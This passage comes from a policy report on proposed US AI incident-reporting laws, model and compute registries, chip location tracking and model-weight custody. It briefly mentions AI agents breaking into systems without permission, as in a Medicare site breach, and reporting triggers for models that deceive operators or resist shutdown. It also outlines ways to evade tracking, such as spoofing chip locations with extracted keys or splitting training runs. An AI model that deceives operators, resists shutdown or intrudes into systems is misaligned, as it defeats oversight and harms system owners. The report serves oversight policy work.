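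This is one of the few clauses in the three bills that would require one federal agency to alert another, but it would give NIST no deadline. NIST also might not know about the violation, because the NSA would have no duty to tell NIST which models it had received. NIST would depend on the provider's own statement, and a provider that avoided both the NSA and the registry would not have made one. Failing to register would not trigger the notice to the Attorney General or the daily fine.

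The registry would cover only models available to the public. The agent that broke into the Medicare site ran on an experimental model for internal use, so the registry would not have included that model.

Incident reporting under Warner's bill would be voluntary. NIST and CISA would set up a public database of incidents, with the names of those affected removed. They would give all reports of the same event a single number, so two companies that each saw part of an attack could learn that they were describing the same one.

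Warner would also have the NSA share intelligence with AI companies that supply the government, in a trial lasting at least three years. Suppose the NSA learned that Northlake Analytics was using false identities to open accounts with an AI developer and copy its model. The NSA could send the developer a version of the warning that left out the source. But the developer could not warn a rival about Northlake without the NSA's permission.

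### Reports that regulators could not use

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, takes the widest view of what developers should report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would then have seven days to report any of the following:

- a model that tries to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, except in a test designed to provoke this
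- the theft of model weights, or an attempt that had a real prospect of success
- an ability that could materially help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect security
- a near miss that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent

If Commerce had designated the model behind the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would probably have been due on 19 August, because the agent had got into a system without permission. The clause on near misses would require a developer to report that a user nearly built a weapon with its model and failed for lack of skill. Australia's review recommends only that the government encourage such reports.

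Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A separate 30-day deadline, as drafted, applies to the updates that developers send later but not to their first reports, so an ordinary report with no update might never reach Congress. This is probably a mistake, since the clause's cross-reference would make more sense if it pointed to the list of reportable events.

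In return for reporting, a developer would get stronger protection than CIRCIA offers. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The same limits would apply to any agency that received the report from Commerce. Governments could still act on facts they obtained independently, and Commerce could use the report to check whether the developer met its reporting duties.

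Agencies could also use a report to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety, but this exception would be hard to apply. If a developer reported that its model could help build a biological weapon, an order to withdraw the model would reduce the risk, but it would also regulate the developer. A court would probably have to decide whether the exception allowed such an order. Until then, developers couldn't be sure how much protection they had.

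The penalty for not reporting could reach $2 million a day. That would make silence expensive if anyone found out.

### Must the recipient pass the report on?

The bills set precise deadlines for companies and few for the agencies that receive their reports.

| Report | Recipient | What the recipient must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | Under Secretary for AI Security | Review it; include it in a yearly anonymised summary for Congress and the president from 2028; let state attorneys general who opt in receive it | The bill does not mention sharing with other federal agencies |
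| FRONTIER Act: auditor's warning of imminent catastrophe | Commerce Secretary | Tell Congress within three days, but only if he issues an emergency order | Suspend or restrict the model |
| Secure A.I. Development Act: release without NSA access | NIST, if it finds out | Notify the Attorney General, with no deadline | The bill does not mention other recipients |
| Secure A.I. Development Act: voluntary incident report | NIST | Decide whether the incident belongs in the public database | Publish an anonymised account |
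| AI Incident Reporting Act: reportable activity | Commerce Secretary | Inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Share it with other agencies, including intelligence and police |

Suppose thieves copied a frontier model's weights on a Monday and the developer found out the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would know by Thursday. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Secretary would know by the following Monday, and if the theft posed an ongoing risk of serious harm, ten members of Congress would know by that Wednesday. Neither bill would guarantee that the report reached the FBI, which could look for the thieves.

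Allowing Commerce to share reports, rather than requiring it to, has some advantages. Commerce could keep trade secrets from officials who don't need them, and a police force would not receive hundreds of reports about models it can do nothing about. FRONTIER similarly limits the reports to staff with a specific need to see them, since a description of how someone stole one company's weights could help a thief steal another's.

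The earlier failures, though, are a strong argument for requiring officials to share reports. The Air Force and the Massachusetts registry neglected duties they already had, so only permitting officials to share is even less likely to work. An official who has a choice can also set a report aside without recording a decision, and an auditor could not later tell whether he had considered it or forgotten it. Both House bills would leave the choice to Commerce, which kept others waiting over Megaspeed.

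CIRCIA would fill part of the gap once its rules take effect, because its 24-hour sharing deadlines would apply to any cyber incident report that Commerce received. The deadlines would probably cover reports of stolen weights, but not reports of a model that deceived its developer or turned out to be good at designing pathogens.

### Where the bills stand

House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Warner had introduced his Senate bill two days earlier, and Moran's text dates from June. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die. The sponsors could reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

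Trahan is already rewriting her proposal. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

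Moran co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to work out the cause through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. This could get news to Congress quickly, but it would depend on which people the members knew.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill, by Moran and California Democrat Ted Lieu, under which companies would instead report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a system to slow down or stop. The bill followed the breach at Hugging Face but might not have covered it. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

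Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. If Congress passed several of these bills as written, a developer might have to report the same event to two officials at Commerce and one at Homeland Security, under different definitions and with deadlines of 3, 7 and 15 days.

### Model registries proposed and in force

The idea of a national model registry is older than these bills. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models record each model's architecture, size, training compute and data, and safety evaluation results. They drew on registries in other high-impact industries and wanted to keep the burden on developers low. Officials would learn much more about the risk from such a registry than from FRONTIER's list of names and addresses.

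The main way to enforce registration would be to require third parties to use only registered models. A bank that wanted to build a service on a model would first check that the model was registered, and a developer that skipped registration would lose customers. This could work better than a small daily fine, and it would give many people outside government a reason to notice a missing entry. It would have less effect on models that developers use only internally, because those models have no customers.

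The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before its training ends. Neither of the proposed American registries would reliably give such early notice of a particular model.

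A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, so it can find models whose developers have not notified it. It must publish a list of the models in this category. National authorities can ask developers for technical documents, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for the Commission to send those authorities each notification.

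China's system is older and closer to licensing. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended filing to generative AI services for the public and added a security assessment, which in practice the provider must pass before launch. For the assessment, the provider tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Under the national standard, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that the state considers off limits.

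The regulator publishes a list of the services that have passed the assessment, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. Each service must display its filing number. Customers can use the number to check a service in seconds, much as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues intended for models. But the registry covers only services offered to the public and omits models that a laboratory keeps internal. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so being listed is weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense used in the American bills.

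### Would registration cost too much?

The tech industry's main complaint about cost is the number of different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

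The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of a registry, because most of those 131 laws have nothing to do with frontier developers. The FRONTIER registration form requires facts that any company's lawyers would have readily available. BIS estimated that a more demanding questionnaire would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours. That is about 333 hours each if divided equally among 15 companies, or two months' work for one employee. The audits in the bill would cost far more, but only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI would need them.

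CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better point at a debate on 1 December, when he argued that inconsistent requirements hit smaller firms hardest and might drive some services out of certain states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. FRONTIER's spending test would exempt such firms from its registry. Warner's bill has no size test, so a start-up that released a small model with dangerous abilities would have to register it and wait three weeks while the NSA had access.

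### Should a federal registry replace the states'?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The same clause would also stop states from enforcing existing laws in these areas, and the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. New York's registry would probably be blocked too, because the clause covers registration requirements that relate to catastrophic risk.

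The ban has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would not have to register for a year. In the meantime, the government could know less about developers than it did before. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

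Others object to the ban itself. It grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have frozen state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its sweeping ban on state laws made it harmful overall. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers also opposed the freeze, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who said in the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ban in the July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

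The argument for replacing state laws is that a company training one model for the whole country should not have to report the same incident to fifty state offices, each with its own format. A single federal recipient could also spot a pattern across companies that no state would see. That advantage depends on the recipient sharing what it learns, but the bill would not require it to share with other federal agencies.

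Trahan's new version would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. That could be hard to decide, because each registry would cover developers that the other would leave out. New York's would include a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years, while FRONTIER's would include the laboratory with $2 billion in spending and $60 million in revenue. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, both registries might survive, and developers would still face much of the patchwork of rules that the industry complains about.

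### Would the government have too much power?

A duty to register can turn into a duty to ask permission, as it has in China, but the FRONTIER registry as written would require a developer only to file its statement and pay the fee. The Under Secretary would have no stated power to refuse a registration.

The bill's emergency orders raise more serious concerns. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, without warning the developer if he judged the risk too urgent to wait. No court could review the order until he made it final, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions could begin and end before a judge reviewed them.

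The bill would place more limits on the government than it faced in June. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for an order and what would end it, hold a hearing within 30 days if the developer asked for one, and bear the burden of proof there. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. These orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreigners.

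Warner's bill raises a different problem because it would give the NSA, an intelligence agency, access to the weights of every new frontier model. A developer might fear that the NSA would look for ways to exploit the model and keep them secret, or that the weights would be easier to steal from the NSA than from the company. Developers also have reason to be cautious because the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term. In the bill's favour, the NSA could not block a release, and developers would not have to follow its security advice. Its testers might also find a dangerous flaw that the developer had missed, while there was still time to fix it.

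The White House has resisted mandatory rules of this kind even when Republicans wrote them. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required incident reports to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Utah Senate. The president could veto a similar federal bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

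## How could compute and model weights be registered?

Under the FRONTIER Act and the other two bills, the federal government would learn who develops powerful models, but not who owns the chips that train and run them. A compute registry would record that ownership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving every state-of-the-art AI chip a unique identifier and tracking its changes of ownership. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. By Belfield's count, many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

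### What an entry for a chip would hold

Suppose a leasing company buys 4,000 chips and puts them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A property firm owns the building, a cloud company operates the chips, and Northlake Analytics rents most of them. Any of the four could be listed as "the holder" on a form with only that field, so a registry entry needs a separate line for each role.

| Item | Who could supply it | What could go wrong |
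|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier and model | Chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD | A repairer swaps chips between servers and tells nobody |
| Server and first buyer | Server builder | The first buyer is a distributor that sells the server on |
| Owner and its parent companies | Owner, with the sales contract | The owner is a shell company, or its shares change hands while the chips stay put |
| Host and site | Data-centre operator, which also measures the power used | The operator sees locked racks and doesn't know what is inside |
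| Transfers | Seller and buyer, separately | Both keep quiet about an illegal sale |
| Large tenants | Cloud company, from its bills | The tenant rents the chips to someone else |
| Status (in use, stored, scrapped) | Owner or host | "Scrapped" chips still work |

Owners and tenants would have to give company registration numbers as well as names, or officials would struggle to match them with the Entity List.

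Most of this information already exists. In its cost estimate for a bill on exported chips, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects companies that make, sell or transfer the chips to have the necessary facts readily available. Keeping the entries correct after the first sale would be harder. If the seller and the buyer must each report a transfer, a clerk can compare the two reports and ask why one lists 4,000 chips and the other 3,900. Bloomberg found the gap of about 50,000 chips in Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed by making a similar comparison with trade records.

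A registry could list data centres instead, as President Biden's order did with very large clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Several data centres can train one model together, and inspectors may fail to find a secret site, but every advanced chip comes from a narrow supply chain that a government can monitor.

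### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon let the Commerce Department build part of such a registry. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to reports of AI chip smuggling into China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

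Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current end-user of each. Commerce could demand this information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. The text doesn't define "end-user". In export control the term usually means the company that receives and operates the goods, so the record might list the cloud company in Johor but not Northlake. The record wouldn't cover chips inside the United States, including those in the largest American training clusters.

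The Chip Security Act would not require Commerce to keep the record. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should, because the record would help enforce export controls now and could help verify a treaty later. Cost is a weak reason to leave it out, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole bill, as the committee approved it, would need ten more BIS employees and $12 million through 2031.

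Commerce would have a year after the bill is signed to issue a final rule requiring a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman notes that the original bill allowed 180 days. Commerce could choose regular audits at the buyer's site, written confirmations from a reliable company that controls the chips, electronic location checks, or another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden country. The requirements could differ by region and company. Rehman also notes that regular audits give a smuggler time to move evidence unless inspectors also come unannounced.

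The duty to report has weakened as the bill has been revised. In March a House committee on China described the bill as making chip manufacturers share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The text that Foreign Affairs approved that month, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS. The duty would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, or there was evidence of tampering. In Huizenga's version the rule "may include" such a duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

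Neither wording sets a deadline in days. Companies would get "reasonable time" to check for a fault or repair it before reporting, and they would need that time. If one chip in a hundred is offline at any moment, a fleet of 100,000 has 1,000 offline chips, nearly all of them broken, idle or disconnected. Huizenga's text also gives BIS no new duty to pass a report to the FBI, the host country or other sellers.

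The bill is now close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had changed it very little. But Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so outsiders could not tell whether reporting was compulsory. Both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill.

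### Can a chip prove where it is?

An electronic location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known place, with a message that proves the chip's identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Malaysia gets the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 27 milliseconds.

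Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, while a slow one may only mean the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Johor from Singapore, just across the strait.

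The method can also fail if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone with the key can fake the chip's location, for example by loading the key onto a computer in Johor while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Chips also can't reply to location checks while they are boxed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the checks show little during shipping and storage. It suggests using them as a first line of detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Checking the unopened boxes at Megaspeed's data centres would have required an inspector.

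IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system for checking chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It recommends combining the system with a central chip registry. A chip's reply to a location check shows only roughly where it is, and someone would have to compare that with the registry's record of where it is supposed to be.

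The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complains that the industry demands proof at global scale before there is a law that would make global use possible.

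Nvidia's actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, though it has not given a start date. The software verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia now tracks more than 100,000 chips this way, so the claim that location tracking is infeasible no longer looks credible. This does not show whether tracking would work against determined smugglers.

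According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), to use the tool, a customer installs a program on its servers that sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool can cryptographically verify the identity of chips only from Nvidia's two newest generations. The H200, which the university in Xian bought, belongs to the generation before them.

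Nvidia also argued in October that the known diversion of chips was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Supporters of the bill disagree. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a hawkish advocacy group, argues that smuggled chips power Chinese companies' AI models. A Senate press release cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the price the university in Xian paid, $800 million would buy about 13,000 H200s. That is a small share of the world's chips, but a developer that got all of them could complete a 10^26-operation training run in a little over seven months.

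Tracking could also make foreign buyers suspicious. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). To limit this risk, Huizenga's text of the bill would not direct Commerce to require any kill switch, any feature that stops a chip outside an approved area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. An official who found a smuggled chip would therefore be unable to turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which every advanced chip would need a licence to run and would have to check it before connecting.

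### Paying people to report smuggling

People who pack servers or sign invoices may learn of a diversion long before a location check detects it. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a person who gave BIS original information that led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collected. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

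BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. If it judged a report credible, it would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not punish workers for reporting. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that people with links to terrorism or on sanctions lists could not collect a reward. BIS would therefore have to check informants against some of the same lists it uses for buyers.

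The regular updates would make it harder for BIS to forget a lead, which few of the other proposals would do. But the bill would not require BIS to finish an investigation or warn sellers. BIS already had an investigation open in the Megaspeed case, so a deadline for opening one would have changed nothing. The reward also depends on the government collecting a fine, and a shell company that vanishes after one shipment won't pay one.

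The House has not passed the bill. It is not one of the three chip measures that Eastland lists as part of the final defence bill, so it will lapse on 3 January unless the House acts on it separately.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

Both the size of a registry and the cost of running it depend on how small a holder must report. A worked example helps to set that limit. Take an H100 on the assumptions used earlier, 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent use. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the chip performs:

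10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations would then need 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None (90 days, 40 per cent use) | 32,000 |
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 |
| One year | 8,000 |
| 30 per cent use | 43,000 |
| Chips two and a half times as fast | 13,000 |
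| A method that needs a tenth of the operations | 3,200 |

A registry that covered only holders of at least 30,000 chips would miss a developer that took a year to complete the run on 8,000 chips. The cluster threshold in President Biden's order was higher still, at roughly 100,000 of these chips, enough to complete the run in about a month.

A chip count also becomes misleading as chips get faster. A registry that recorded each chip's model could instead add up the chips' total speed and keep the same limit when a new generation arrives.

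The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because a more efficient developer could fall below the legal threshold with an equally able model. Specialists disagree about which way to move the threshold. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it keeps covering only the few largest systems as everyone's computing power grows. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies without burdening others. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a way to halt dangerous training and worry that better methods will make any fixed threshold obsolete. They suggest adjusting it whenever a model matches the previous best with less compute. The threshold has to fall if the aim is to find every model above a certain level of danger.

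A threshold can miss large projects even when officials set it well. A developer could split a training run among four sites with 8,000 chips each, connected by a fast network. A threshold of 10,000 chips per site would miss all four, but one that counted all of an owner's sites together would catch them if they had the same owner. If the developer rented the chips from four different owners, only the tenants' names would show that the sites were connected.

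Training thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model can gain ability by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer. In its example, a system that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if it used more compute to answer each question. About 320 chips could complete the smaller training run in 90 days. Developers can also start from someone else's model or reuse its parts, and compress the result to run on a personal computer. A compute registry would therefore be much better at finding very large training runs than at finding every dangerous model.

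### Checking the customers of cloud companies

A registry of owners contains little information about a renter like Northlake, so it needs help from cloud companies. Under the assumptions above, a 10^26-operation run takes about 69 million chip-hours, however the developer divides them. Ansari describes a proposal by researchers Egan and Heim for each provider to add up the chip-hours on a customer's bills and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's data or code.

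If the warning came at a quarter of the threshold, a provider would notice a customer after about 17 million chip-hours. A developer that divided the run equally among five providers would use only 14 million at each and set off no warnings. To catch it, providers would have to report smaller totals to a common recipient, and someone would have to establish that the five account holders were one company. This is why proposals for customer checks would have providers identify a large customer's real owners, key staff and purpose, as banks do. President Biden's order applied identity checks to foreign customers of American cloud companies.

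A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes some of these checks necessary abroad. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), exporters need a licence for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need one if it starts using chips it already has to serve such a company. To follow the rule, the operator has to find out where its big customers are based and who owns them.

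The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes a sales executive at an American reseller with an office in Malaysia who fears "vilifying an entire region". Honest customers who had already passed background checks now face further compliance requirements. The complaint is fair, and a registry might help, since a customer with a verified entry could reasonably expect a quicker licence.

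Existing law may not let Commerce control rented computing power. Nvidia, which says it will apply the rule worldwide, has asked Congress to write this power into law. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would do so, and a measure in the final defence bill also covers remote access by Chinese companies. The gap is large, and smuggling estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, don't cover it, because they count only chips and servers physically moved into China, not chips that Chinese customers use in other countries.

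Checking everyone who uses a finished model would be much harder than checking customers who train large ones. A big training customer has one account and a job that lasts for months, while a popular model receives huge numbers of small requests, many automated. Monitoring individual requests also reveals far more about a person than counting chip-hours.

### Chip accounting for international agreements

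Researchers who study AI treaties have designed a stricter system, because one government would not take another's word for what its chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart's version works much like a financial audit:

1. The two governments establish how many AI chips exist and where, from declarations, visits and records of the factories that make them.
2. Cameras, repeat inspections or electronic checks confirm that the chips stay there.
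3. Each data centre keeps a log of the jobs its chips perform.
4. Inspectors verify the log, for example by running part of a job again and comparing the results.
5. The data centre shows that the hours nobody has verified are too few for a forbidden training run.

A site with 50,000 chips can provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verified 80 million of them, 28 million would remain, well short of the 69 million that a 10^26-operation run needs. But three such sites would have 84 million unverified hours, enough for a secret run if they worked together. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unverified hours across the whole country.

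They could also make such cooperation impractical. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, but a chip used only to answer questions sends out only a small amount of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. This needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to check the cables.

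Rerunning jobs is harder because both governments would have to trust the computers used not to leak secrets. A tamper-proof meter on each chip could make some of this unnecessary. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

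*Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions but still finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and others after major investment. Scher and Thiergart stress that most of their methods need years of research, but that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. An ordinary national registry wouldn't need all of this, but it would provide the starting count of chips, which a government would find very hard to reconstruct years later.

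### Why nobody can count copies of model weights

A chip can be in only one place at a time, and making another requires a factory, whereas model weights are files that can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. The original files stay in place, and the developer might not notice the copying.

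Even an honest developer would struggle to say how many copies of a model's weights it has. It saves versions during training, keeps backups, and loads the weights onto many groups of chips to serve customers. The number can change hourly with demand, so a registry that recorded it would be out of date at once. A correct count would also leave out stolen copies.

Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, to recognise an exact copy of a registered model's weights. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a thief who trained the model a little more, or stored it at lower precision, would have a file that matched no fingerprint in the registry.

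A weight registry would therefore have to record who is responsible for the weights instead of recording copies. For each powerful model, it could list the custodians, meaning every company or agency with permission to keep the full weights. It could also list the sites where the weights are kept, transfers to new custodians, and known or suspected thefts. The reporting rules under President Biden's order covered part of this.

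The registry could also record how well model weights are protected. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but no AI company met it in 2024. Limiting how much data can leave the site is one useful protection. If a data centre let out no more than 50 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model over the network would take at least 40 days, giving security staff time to notice.

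Once a developer publishes model weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. A registry could record the developer and the publication date, but a list of custodians would be meaningless because anyone could have a copy. Several events would still be worth reporting, including some that occur after publication.

| Event | Who would notice | What a notice could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
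| A developer decides to publish weights | The developer | A last chance for outside tests |
| Weights go to a new custodian or country | Sender and recipient | A check of the recipient against the Entity List and other lists |
| A drive goes missing, or a large amount of data leaves a site without explanation | Security staff or the cloud company | A search for the thief, and a warning to others with the same weakness |
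| A custodian goes bankrupt or changes owners | The custodian or its administrator | Deletion or protection of its copy |
| A stolen model appears on a cloud platform | The platform or another user | Removal from that platform and a warning to others |
| Someone finds a dangerous ability in a published model | The developer or an outside tester | Time for likely victims to prepare |

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports of theft, but neither would create a record of who had permission to hold the weights. Without that record, an investigator who found a copy at a small hosting company would first have to ask the developer whether the company was allowed to have it.

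Notices about models with published weights have less effect. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, and the notice won't reach a person running it at home. But controls outside the model can still work after retraining, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training*. A cloud platform that receives a warning can still refuse to host the altered version or close the account that offers it.

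### The registry as a target

A complete registry would be worth stealing. A saboteur could use the chip records to find where a country's computing power is concentrated, and the tenants' names would reveal companies' plans. A thief could use a list of weight custodians and their security levels to choose which site to try first.

Officials could reduce the damage by keeping records of chips, tenants and weight custodians in separate databases with separate staff. The registry doesn't have to include the weights themselves or the chips' secret keys, and it could show most readers a country or region instead of an address. Scher and Thiergart note that electronic checks can be set up to reveal only a chip's general location.

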